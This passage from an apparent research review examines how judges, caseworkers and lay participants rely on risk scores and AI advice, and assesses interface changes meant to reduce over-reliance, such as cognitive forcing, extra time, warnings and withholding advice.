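This experiment doesn't contradict the one on poor and affluent defendants. Jonnson and Viljoen didn't vary the boy's wealth separately from his other circumstances, so they couldn't have detected a score having opposite effects for rich and poor defendants. Still, the rating did not make judges more pessimistic about the high-risk boy, which is some evidence against the fear that a "high risk" label always makes people harsher. But only about 7% of the judges they invited gave usable answers, and those who did may have been unusually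 interested in risk tools.

### Risk information before the verdict

A defendant's risk of reoffending is relevant to sentencing but not to guilt. Courts in the United States typically withhold risk information until after a guilty verdict, while in Belgium and the Netherlands it is in the court file from the start. In *Justice at Risk?*, De Beuf, van Es and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing this information affects verdicts in three experiments with 368 Belgian students, 236 Dutch students and 75 Belgians eligible for jury service.

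All the participants read about a man who denied a serious assault. The evidence was deliberately inconclusive and included a hesitant identification by the victim's girlfriend. At the end of the file, one group read that a risk assessment had rated the man's risk of future violence as high, another read that it had rated the risk as low, and a third saw no risk information.

Verdicts did not differ significantly in any of the experiments. In the first, 79.3% of participants found the man guilty after a high rating, 70.2% after a low rating and 73.2% without a rating. The 9-point gap between the high and low groups has a margin of error of about 11 points, so a moderate effect is still possible. Among the Dutch students, though, the proportions were almost the same. The two later experiments also found no effect on how people rated the evidence.

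The rating did affect how much people believed the defendant. In the first experiment, the only one to measure this, the average credibility of his denial was 4.22 out of 10 after a low rating, 3.28 after a high rating and 3.50 without a rating. People who found him more credible were also more likely to acquit. A low rating therefore seems to have helped him, whereas the researchers had expected a high one to hurt him. The researchers can't show that greater credibility led to acquittals, because people who already doubted his guilt would find his denial more credible.

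In the first experiment, the paragraphs with the high and low ratings differed in only one word. The later versions were more realistic but added other differences. The high-risk man was unemployed, smoked marijuana and spent time with friends who caused trouble, while the low-risk man had a job and lived with his parents. An anonymous reviewer of De Beuf and colleagues' paper pointed out that such facts could influence people independently of the rating. This would be a serious problem if the later experiments had found an effect. It matters less because they found none, even though the facts and the rating pointed in the same direction.

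De Beuf and colleagues acknowledge that the rating's position may explain why the verdicts hardly changed. They had expected a high rating to affect how people read the evidence, but participants saw it only after they had read everything else. A rating on the first page might have had more influence. But late information can also change how people see earlier evidence. The team cites a 2017 study by Rassin in which people learned of a suspect's psychiatric history after the evidence and then rated that evidence as stronger. De Beuf and colleagues didn't vary the rating's position, so their experiments can't show whether it mattered.

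In an earlier Dutch experiment that they describe, a psychological report on the defendant made guilty verdicts more common. Adding risk information to the report reduced the share of guilty verdicts from 94% to 80%, whether the stated risk was high or low. This looks a little like dilution, although the risk information may also have given readers something new to think about.

### Putting the relevant facts first

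Some forensic psychologists recommend controlling the order in which an assessor reads a case file. The assessor first sees only the facts needed for a risk tool, calculates the score, and then reads the rest. The psychologists hope that irrelevant details will have less influence on an assessor who has already formed a view from the relevant ones.

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, tested this with 308 people, most of whom had no experience of risk assessment. They applied four items from a real risk scale to a fictional man in prison for rape. The scale put his risk below average, with a 12% chance of committing another violent offence, including sexual offences, within five years. Participants then said whether their own assessment would be above, below or equal to the scale's result.

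One group saw only the facts that the scale needed. Before applying the scale, a second group also read details meant to suggest high risk, such as a lack of empathy for the victim. A third group read the same details after seeing the scale's result but before giving their own assessment.

In the first group, 48% departed from the scale's result, compared with 76% of people who read the additional details first and 72% of those who read them later. Nearly all departures were upwards. Their average size was also about the same in both orders, so putting the relevant facts first gave no detectable protection. When Oberlader and Verschuere excluded people who had made mistakes in applying the scale, the evidence for equal effects weakened, with 82% departing in one order and 76% in the other.

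People who applied the scale before reading the other details could form a view without them, but a recency effect may have cancelled any benefit. Applying the scale first keeps the other details from influencing the score, but people can still give the score little weight after reading those details.

The additional details were irrelevant in the sense that the scale didn't use them, but they may still have been diagnostic, because a fact can help predict reoffending even if a particular scale leaves it out. The effect also differed from the usual dilution effect, because the details suggested a higher risk. About three-quarters of those who rated the risk higher than the scale did cited the details as a reason.

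Research with mock jurors is more hopeful. Kamorowski's *Risk in the eye of the beholder* reports that information from a risk tool corrected most of the effects of jurors' biased first judgments. This may be compatible with Oberlader and Verschuere's finding, because the two studies use different measures. Someone whose estimate falls from 60% to 15% after seeing a score of 12% has corrected most of the difference, but would still count as departing from the score in Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment.

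Kamorowski also found that mistaken beliefs about sexual reoffending continued to influence people. Such beliefs could explain why almost half of Oberlader and Verschuere's first group departed from the scale despite seeing no additional details. Many said they expected sexual offenders in general to reoffend more often. Changing the order of a file can't remove beliefs its readers already hold.

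### What written cases leave out

Experiments with short written cases, called vignettes, let researchers change one fact and keep everything else the same, but they leave out much of what judges normally see. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that participants in experiments on risk prediction usually receive a few consistent and relevant facts, while real judges face police reports, victim statements and unstructured clinical opinions. Among all that material, a risk score might stand out because it is simple, or it might be overlooked.

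These vignettes also leave out argument by counsel. A defence lawyer could point out that a score relies on old arrests, and a prosecutor could cite the same score as proof of danger, so the judge would see it together with reasons to accept or reject it. In a 2013 experiment that Oberlader and Verschuere describe, trained assessors rated an offender's risk higher when they thought the prosecution had hired them than when they thought the defence had. The difference was smaller with a highly standardised tool but did not disappear. Experts hired by opposing sides may therefore give a court different scores for the same person.

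A score may also influence judges through lawyers who don't mention it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges setting bail claimed to consider many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If judges still do this, a score could affect them mainly by changing what the prosecutor asks for. An experiment that gives the score straight to a judge would not measure this indirect effect. De Beuf and colleagues point out that US prosecutors and defence lawyers also sometimes use risk information in plea negotiations, where it can influence the outcome before any trial.

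Real judges are also accountable, since they may have to explain a decision in open court and a higher court may overturn it. Oberlader and Verschuere asked participants to write down their reasons, but nobody was going to question them. Accountability might lead a judge to check a score more carefully, or to follow it because a decision that matches an official tool is easier to defend. It could also make irrelevant facts more influential, as it did for the students who expected an interview in Tetlock and Boettger's dilution experiment.

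## What deployed systems show

When officials are given a risk score, the same reform usually brings other changes, which may include training, a new rule, or a default (the action that goes ahead unless someone gives a reason against it). If decisions then change, a before-and-after comparison measures the effect of the whole package. It doesn't show how much of the change came from the score's content, let alone from when or where the score appeared.

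Imai and colleagues' *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly selected cases, a judge deciding on bail received scores from the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation based on them. In the other cases, the judge received neither. The trial can therefore measure the combined effect of the scores and the recommendation, but not the separate effect of each.

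The outcome is also hard to measure. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial, examines whether the judge released people on a signature bond, which requires no payment up front, or demanded cash bail. But the judge could also order drug testing, monitoring or a ban on approaching someone, and a score might change those conditions without changing the type of bond.

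### A recommended default in Kentucky

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a Kentucky reform that changed the recommendation but not how officials calculated the score. After an arrest, a pretrial officer added up points for factors such as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear in court, and then phoned a judge. The officer told the judge only whether the total was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). Within a few minutes, the judge decided whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

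In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone in the low- and moderate-risk categories. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk". High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so Albright used them as a comparison group. In a dataset of about 131,000 cases, the rate of release without money bail among low- and moderate-risk defendants started at 31% and rose by 15 percentage points relative to the change among high-risk defendants.

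Part of that rise came from the law's other change, which made the risk category a compulsory part of the phone call. Some judges may not have heard the category before. Albright compared defendants just above and just below each cut-off to separate the effects of the two changes. The table shows how much more often judges released those on the lower-risk side without money bail.

| Cut-off | Before the law | After the law |
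|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high (13 or 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Low or moderate (5 or 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

After the law, the recommendation covered only one side of the upper cut-off, and the gap there nearly doubled. It covered both sides of the lower cut-off, where the gap hardly changed. From the ratio of 7.9 to 9.9, Albright infers that judges had already used the risk category in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation itself raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points near the upper cut-off. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 got such release, so this is an increase of 30–40%. (McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), a plain-language account, gives 50%, a figure from an earlier draft.)

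The range of 4.6 to 6.2 understates the uncertainty. It comes from varying one assumption and leaves out chance variation, which is considerable because the data cover less than three months before the law.

The lower cut-off also gives some evidence about how the form of a score affects decisions. Defendants with 5 and 6 points pose nearly the same risk, but after the law, judges released those with 5 points without money bail about 10 percentage points more often. Unlike the veterinary radiologists who responded to a red flag, Kentucky judges couldn't see the number behind the label. It was reasonable for them to treat "low" and "moderate" defendants differently, because the labels didn't show that the two groups were almost alike.

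Albright attributes the recommendation's effect to judges being able, after the law, to share the blame for a mistake with the legislature. McKay points out that a judge's mistake is visible only when a released defendant commits a crime or misses court, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done. To test whether the recommendation did more than convey risk, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could already tell that these defendants were low-risk, but release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

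That is good evidence that the recommendation did not work only by informing judges about risk. It is weaker evidence that it worked by giving judges cover, because two other effects of the law could each have produced the same rise. The law made clear to judges what the legislature wanted, and it made the stricter choice slightly more work, because an override now needed a reason.

Most decisions still went against the default. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the median Kentucky judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The share of these defendants who got out of jail before trial rose only from 63% to 67%. Some of those who benefited from the recommendation would probably have paid their bail and left anyway.

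In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores. This was mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded to it less.

### A tick box in Virginia

From 2002, Virginia judges sentencing people for drug, theft or fraud offences received a set of paper worksheets that included a risk assessment. The cover page prominently displayed the recommended sentence range, and right beneath it was a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". An official ticked the box if the offender's risk score fell below a cut-off. The score itself appeared only on the later pages.

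*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just above and just below the cut-off. Those with a tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) puts the difference in sentence length at 1.75 months on an average sentence of just under 11 months, with a margin of error of about 1.6 months.

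Offenders on either side of the cutoff had almost the same score, so the tick must explain the gap. But the tick also brought alternatives to jail within the sentencing guidelines, and judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside them. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of seeing the tick on the cover page from the effect of avoiding the paperwork.

The state had hoped to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Judges followed 44% of the recommendations for diversion, yet overall incarceration didn't fall. The appendix's estimate, from 64,594 cases, is a rise of 1.0 percentage point with a margin of error of 1.7. If the recommendations made judges more lenient and the total stayed the same, judges must have become harsher towards people without one. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges responded as much to the absence of a recommendation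 as to its presence.

When a design flags only some cases, people can draw conclusions from the absence of a flag. Once judges know that a tick means low risk, they can read an empty box as a warning, even though an empty box is not a recommendation against the offender. A flag meant only to help some offenders may therefore hurt the rest. People can make a similar inference when a display that gives advice only in some cases shows none.

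Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders also had an unintended effect. A high score raised the upper limit of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and no score could lower it. Offenders just above the first cut-off got longer sentences than those just below. But after the tool arrived, sentences for rape fell by about 24% relative to those for offences without a risk tool. Stevenson and Doleac think low scores protected lenient judges from a public backlash, as several judges had suggested in interviews. The tool gave no probability of reoffending, so judges can't have learned from it directly that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. The 24% estimate rests on a small group, because sex offenders made up only 3% of cases.

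Compliance with the nonviolent tool was low, but judges may have accepted its estimates of risk and disagreed about what to do with them, like the GPs who would accept many unnecessary referrals to find one cancer. The tool added 13 points for being under 30, more than the 9 it added for five or more earlier spells in jail or prison. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and they often diverted young offenders despite high scores. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, incarceration would have fallen but young people would have received longer sentences.

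The score was also a weak guide to reoffending. Given one person who was later convicted of another felony and one who wasn't, it ranked the first higher only about 58% of the time, less often than the pretrial tools described earlier. Stevenson and Doleac's more complex model, which used more information, reached only 59%. The same judges might have given more weight to an accurate tool on the same form. Their use of this score seems to have declined over time.

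### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

The evidence from Kentucky and Virginia shows whether officials follow a recommendation, but not whether they notice a faulty one. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study this in real decisions. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, their screens showed a risk score from 1 to 20. Cases with the highest predicted chance of a child being placed outside the home also carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

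The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, which made some displayed scores too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores without the fault and analysed 11,802 referrals. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right.

Staff did respond to the tool. After it was introduced, the share of cases they investigated among those that qualified for a mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. But they followed the tool less often when it was wrong, investigating 57% of the cases that carried the label by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases that carried it. Because the 66% includes the mistaken labels, the rate for correct labels must have been higher.

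Staff were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of the first group, compared with 15% of the second. For scores that were too high, staff showed a clear pattern of correction only at the top of the scale.

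Hotline staff could correct a wrong score without suspecting a fault. They had the call and the county's records on the children and adults involved, which held hundreds of pieces of information, including criminal history and earlier child-welfare cases. When the fault removed a family's history from the calculation, workers could still read that history in the records and decide to investigate.

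Participants in laboratory experiments often see little more than a short profile and the AI output. If the profile doesn't reveal the error, even a careful person can't tell a wrong output from a right one. Laboratory rates of over-reliance may therefore be too high for trained staff with a full file. Allegheny may understate over-reliance in other settings, because the errors there came from missing data that staff could find elsewhere. People may do much worse when a model gets a case wrong for reasons that no record shows.

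The lower rate for mistaken labels doesn't rule out over-reliance either. Suppose that, without a label, staff would have investigated 45% of those cases. The mistaken labels would then have caused 12 unnecessary investigations per 100 cases, even though staff overrode them more often than correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't reproduce the fault in cases from before the tool, so the baseline is unknown.

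The staff may have done well partly because they had learned to screen calls without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well. It may also have helped that the screen showed no reasons for the score. Staff who saw a list of the inputs might have spotted the fault, but they might also have decided they didn't need to open the original records.

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts, where people had made mistakes in working out recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and discount those that were mistakenly high. Hotline staff showed the opposite pattern and were best at catching scores that were too low, perhaps because each group resisted the error it most feared making.

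### Clicks on search pages

The hotline staff could correct a score because they looked at other evidence. People who see an AI summary on a search page can also look at other evidence by opening the results below it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked how often they did, using browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. These adults made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and 18% of those searches produced an AI summary.

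| Next step after the search page | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The summaries didn't necessarily cause the difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of search than others. It produced one for 8% of searches of one or two words and for 53% of those with ten words or more. Someone who types only a company's name probably wants its website and will click, while someone who types a full question may be satisfied with a sentence on the results page. Pew Research Center collected the results pages in April, a few weeks after the searches, so some may have differed from those people saw.

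Clicks show whether people follow links to the surrounding evidence, but they don't measure how much people believe the summary. A person who distrusts the summary may close the page and ask a friend, while someone who believes it completely may still click a link to learn more. Someone who never clicks can also read the short extracts under each result and find that they contradict the summary. The experiment with mock search pages measured attitudes directly, but neither kind of study records both what people read and what they believe afterwards.

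The 2026 field studies of AI Overviews and university admissions, described earlier, come closer to isolating a single feature of an AI output, but researchers did not randomly assign the output's timing or position in either study.

A court could test the effect of timing or placement with small changes to its existing procedure. Kentucky's officers could have given the risk category at the start of some calls and at the end of others, chosen at random. Virginia could have moved the tick box to the last page in a random half of its files. Judges would have had the same information under the same law, so any difference in their decisions beyond chance would have to come from when they heard the category or where they saw the tick box.

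## Tests of interface changes meant to reduce over-reliance

An interface change that makes people more sceptical of an AI can lower their accuracy when the AI is right as well as raise it when the AI is wrong. Suppose pretrial officers using interface A decide correctly in 97% of the cases where the AI is right and 30% of the cases where it is wrong. With interface B, which adds a step that makes them think longer, the figures are 92% and 55%.

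| How often the AI is right | Correct decisions with A | Correct decisions with B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.3% | 88.3% |
| 83.3% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| 70% | 76.9% | 80.9% |

B loses 5 points when the AI is right and gains 25 when it is wrong, so the interfaces do equally well when the AI is right five times as often as it is wrong, or about 83% of the time. With a more accurate AI, B still reduces over-reliance but produces more mistakes overall. The break-even point also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If following a wrong output did twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, B would be better up to an accuracy of about 91%.

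Studying over-reliance requires many wrong outputs, so researchers often use an AI that is less accurate than a hospital would accept. For example, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used visual puzzles chosen so that the AI was right on six out of ten. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, people corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw a written explanation and 37.5% when they saw its probabilities. They agreed with 84.2% of its right answers with an explanation and 75.8% with probabilities. At these rates, showing probabilities leads to more correct decisions than showing explanations only if the AI is right less than about 72% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant, with just 20 people per display, so these figures illustrate the calculation but don't settle which display is better.

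A change can also improve both figures. On questions from a law school admission test, the same team found that explanations raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2% and correction of wrong ones from 27.5% to 47.5%. Both figures can improve when an interface helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones. If it only makes people more or less trusting, one figure improves and the other worsens.

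### Cognitive forcing

Buçinca and colleagues found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an AI output, reduced over-reliance significantly more than simply explaining the AI's recommendations. However, the designs that improved people's performance tended to be less trusted and less liked. Forcing helped most among people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking, so an organisation that adds a forcing step may see the smallest benefit among staff who are least inclined to check the AI's output.

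Explanations can themselves increase reliance, so forcing may look better when compared with explained outputs than with bare ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a later experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Judging the risk of violence is much closer to a pretrial officer's work than solving a puzzle is.

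Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested two other forcing steps with 108 people who answered questions about meals for diabetes patients. Participants answered each of 20 questions first alone, then after seeing the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of extra support.

Before the extra support appeared, people gave up their own answers about as readily for a wrong AI suggestion as for a right one, according to the published counts. Where the AI was wrong, they had given 203 correct answers alone and abandoned 94 of them (46%) after seeing its suggestion. Where it was right, they had made 481 mistakes alone and corrected 200 of them (42%).

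One forcing step asked participants to state their own confidence, and another asked them questions written by the AI to prompt reflection. Neither significantly improved accuracy, but showing the AI's confidence did. The team suggests that the forcing steps may have lowered accuracy by demanding too much effort. However, each kind of support had only 18 participants, and the team tested each group separately, so the experiment doesn't show that any kind was better than another.

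A language model can also prompt reflection by asking questions instead of giving answers. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team analysed the choices of 3,793 adults in the UK and US in scenarios designed to trigger known biases. Some participants had no AI, and others could click to consult one. The rest had to consult an AI before answering; one group got ordinary advice, and the other was encouraged to reflect.

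| Group | Finished the study | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 94% | 5 min 59 s |
| AI on request | 83% | 7 min 20 s |
| Ordinary AI advice required | 70% | 9 min 49 s |
| Reflective AI required | 65% | 9 min 48 s |

The reflective AI generally did no better than ordinary AI advice. In one scenario, a taxi driver takes the route that an accurate app rates as more reliable, and either arrives on time or gets stuck. Without AI, people who read that the driver got stuck were 32 percentage points more likely to choose the less reliable route next time than people who read that he arrived on time. Ordinary AI advice reduced this gap to 10 points, a significantly larger reduction than with the reflective AI. The reflective AI did make people's answers to two moral dilemmas more consistent, at least when the dilemmas came in one order.

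Ordinary AI advice made one bias worse. When people chose a magazine subscription, adding a clearly inferior option influenced those who had to read the AI's advice but hardly affected those without AI. This may be because, in BIT's own user tests, the model tended to steer people towards the cheap subscription when the inferior option was absent and towards an expensive one when it was present.

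The high dropout rate is a drawback of required consultation. It also weakens the comparison, because the people who finished may have been more patient than those who left. An official can't abandon a case file, but might click through the questions without thinking. Any benefit also seems to have been short-lived. When the researchers removed the AI and presented two similar scenarios, they found no significant differences in bias between the groups.

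### Extra time

A designer can also slow people down without asking them anything. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments. In the first, people predicted whether a student would pass a class, and those who had 25 seconds disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than those who had 10. The team concluded that extra time reduced anchoring on the AI.

Collins objects that following the AI was sensible given what participants knew. The researchers had told them it was 85% accurate and had chosen 15 training examples to match. For the test, the researchers reversed eight of the AI's predictions, which left it right only 58% of the time. A person who believed the 85% figure would have needed a strong reason to overrule the AI. On this view, participants treated the AI's prediction as evidence and gave it too much weight because the researchers had misled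 them about its quality. Collins also points out that the effect of time barely reached statistical significance and that the paper didn't report overall accuracy for this experiment.

The second experiment tested a more selective use of extra time. The researchers trained an AI without three useful facts that participants could see, such as how long each student studied. Some participants got 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 when it was confident. A second group got 18 seconds every time, and a third was randomly given either 10 or 25.

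People without AI were more accurate than any of these groups when the AI was wrong, and less accurate when it was right. Collins reads the published charts as showing that every condition that reduced agreement with wrong predictions also reduced agreement with right ones. Overall accuracy was therefore about the same throughout. This is plausible because the AI was right only about 60% of the time, so a 2-point loss in accuracy on right predictions would cancel a 3-point gain on wrong ones.

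Collins is right that these experiments don't establish a bias, since participants were using the information they had. But a designer can have good reason to add time even when people are reasoning well. Staff whose supplier has exaggerated an AI's accuracy are in much the same position as the participants, and extra time could limit the harm. Telling them the true accuracy would address the cause more directly, but neither experiment tested that.

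Collins argues that people usually follow AI too little. He cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This supports his claim only where the AI was better, because where the person was better, the shortfall came from giving the AI too much influence. Collins also reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues. People who could make small adjustments to a model's forecasts did about as well as the model, while those who could overrule ten of its forecasts did worse. Giving those people more time to find reasons to disagree might have increased their errors.

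### Warnings

A written warning is easy to add, which may be why courts and regulators like it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but required any presentence report containing a score to include a written caution. The caution must explain, among other things, that the scores rely on data about groups, that the company keeps its method secret, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

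Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested warnings about the limitations of machine advice in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021), with 878 US lay people with jury experience. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the chance of reoffending and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Participants did not become better at identifying who would reoffend. Using plainer language or adding that the machine's predictions were not very accurate made little difference.

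The researchers then combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers. People followed the advice less often, but their use of it fell more when it was closer to the truth. In the earlier COMPAS experiment by Vaccaro and Waldo, a warning about racial bias also produced no clear gain in accuracy.

A warning that appears in every file doesn't help an officer identify which scores are wrong. Suppose it makes officers reject 10 more of every 100 outputs, whether or not they are right. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting an output means choosing the opposite answer. The warning therefore improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than half the time, in which case the organisation should stop using the AI. A warning might do more good if it appeared only where the AI is least reliable, such as in cases with missing records.

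Telling people that a number is meaningless may not remove its influence. In one of BIT's scenarios, people said whether the number of babies born each day in the US was above or below either 100 or 50,000, and then gave their own estimate. The question stated that the comparison number was random. Without AI, the median estimate was still about 24,000 higher among those who saw the larger number, although the true figure is about 9,900. Ordinary AI advice reduced the difference to about 2,000, presumably because it gave people better information than the comparison number did. Everyone saw the statement that the number was random, so the experiment can't show whether the statement helped.

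The effect of a warning might also depend on whether people read it before or after forming their own view. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment on this question, in which people make repeated forecasts in a task modelled on aviation. The four groups see the AI output either before or after making their own judgment, with or without accuracy warnings. The work is still in progress and has no published results.

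### Advice withheld on some cases

A system can try to withhold bad advice rather than rely on people to spot it. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* tested a rule that used a person's first answer to determine whether to show them the algorithm's. The researchers trained the rule on 6,250 earlier predictions to identify when the algorithm was likely to be closer to the truth than the person.

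They then had 1,096 people each review 50 defendants and estimate the chance that each defendant would violate the terms of their pretrial release. Everyone answered alone first, and those who saw advice could revise their answer. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect prediction scores 1. In the last two columns, any estimate above 30% counts as a high-risk rating.

| When people saw advice | Average score | Rated high-risk, among those who kept the terms | Rated low-risk, among those who violated them |
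|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Every case | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| Random cases | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Cases chosen by the rule | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Only when the algorithm was in fact closer | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

The rule showed advice in 37% of cases and was right about whether to show it 74% of the time. People who used it scored significantly higher than those who saw advice in every case, but the gain was small. About a third of the defendants violated their release terms, so someone who ignored the files and answered 30% every time would also have scored about 0.78. The bottom row shows what could be achieved with a perfect rule, which no real system could use because it requires knowing the outcome.

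Under the rule, people gave far fewer high-risk ratings to defendants who kept the terms than when advice was always shown, but they also missed more of those who violated them. This is probably because most defendants keep the terms, so a person's low first estimate is usually closer to the truth than the algorithm's. A rule trained on such data will tend to withhold advice when the first estimate is low and show it when the estimate is high. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a court weighs unnecessary detention against a violation.

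For the same reason, one of the paper's comparisons with the algorithm is misleading. People who used the rule outperformed the algorithm on a score based on absolute error instead of squared error, but predicting 0% for every defendant would have outperformed both on that score.

Withholding some advice made the rest more influential. The average weight people gave the advice they saw was 0.32 when it appeared in every case, 0.77 when it appeared at random and 0.81 when the rule determined when to show it. Within the random group, people who happened to see advice less often also followed it more. The researchers call this a scarcity effect, though they acknowledge that other differences between the groups may have contributed. Any bad advice the rule fails to filter out may therefore do more harm than it would if advice appeared in every case.

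Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found that people's response to an AI withholding advice depends on how expert they think they are. The 455 participants each made eight decisions about personal finance. The AI gave one group advice on every decision, but showed the other group "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

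| Participants | Advice every time | Some advice withheld |
|---|---|---|
| High self-rated expertise (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among the others could be due to chance, but the two groups' responses differed by a statistically significant amount. Average acceptance hardly changed because about three-quarters of participants were in the lower row. Withholding advice seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest, since their acceptance fell over time when they got advice on every decision.

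Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to a lighter mental burden. But by their estimate, the lighter burden accounts for only about 2.3 points of the 15-percentage-point increase in acceptance among self-rated experts. Also, in cases where the other group got no advice, the comparison group got a recommendation, which could be to switch from one good option to another equally good one. Such pointless disagreement might have put experts off, although the team's checks found no sign of this.

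All the advice in this experiment was correct, so the experiment can't show how withholding affects over-reliance. Self-rated experts who become more willing to accept advice will presumably accept more wrong advice too, unless they can tell that it's wrong.

The opposite approach is to let the AI decide the clear cases alone. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the system had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI gave it a much higher probability than the next most likely answer, and had kept the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy on the visual puzzles would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The whole gain would have come from preventing people from rejecting the AI's right answers, because the share of its wrong answers that were corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. The calculation used answers people had already given, so the approach still needs to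 be tested in a new experiment. In a court, this approach would also remove the official from decisions that the law may require a person to make.

### The order of the cases

Officials usually see many cases in a row, and a decision about one may affect the next. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, studied this using 26,174 ratings of graduate programme applicants by 117 reviewers. The longer a reviewer had gone without recommending anyone, the less likely they were to recommend the next applicant (a correlation of −0.25). The researchers interpret this as evidence that reviewers anchor on their own recent decisions.

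Differences between reviewers could produce the same correlation without any anchoring. A strict reviewer has longer runs of rejections than a lenient one and is also less likely to accept the next applicant. Reviewers could also choose the order of the files, so some may have grouped weak applicants together.

Echterhoff and colleagues had 90 online workers read product reviews and decide whether each product interested them. In some sequences, an algorithm chose the next review to counteract the effect of earlier decisions. This raised agreement with the original reviewers' star ratings by about 7% compared with random order, and the best version weakened the correlation from −0.22 to −0.15. Simply alternating strong and weak products raised agreement by 3%.

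These gains are hard to interpret, because a stranger's star rating doesn't establish whether someone else wants a product. The method might also create a problem in a court or admissions office, because the algorithm has to predict which cases are strong to balance the sequence. If reviewers worked out that strong and weak files alternate, they could infer the algorithm's prediction from each file's place in the queue, even with no score on the screen.

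The order of an AI's successes and failures could also matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) cite a 2021 study in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Beck and colleagues tested a similar idea with 2,784 people who checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions in tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure that supposedly came from an AI. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest.

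Starting with a few AI mistakes made no meaningful difference to how people handled the remaining seven tables. They may have judged each suggestion afresh, as Beck and colleagues propose. They may also have missed some of the early errors, in which case they had no reason to trust the AI less. Designers who hope to teach caution this way would probably have to point out the mistakes.

### More work for people who disagree

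Cognitive forcing makes people do extra work before they accept an output, but many real systems require extra work to reject one. Kentucky judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommended release, and hotline staff in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to leave some high-scoring cases uninvestigated. Beck and colleagues tested a mild version of this requirement. To reject a suggestion, half of their participants only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct figure.

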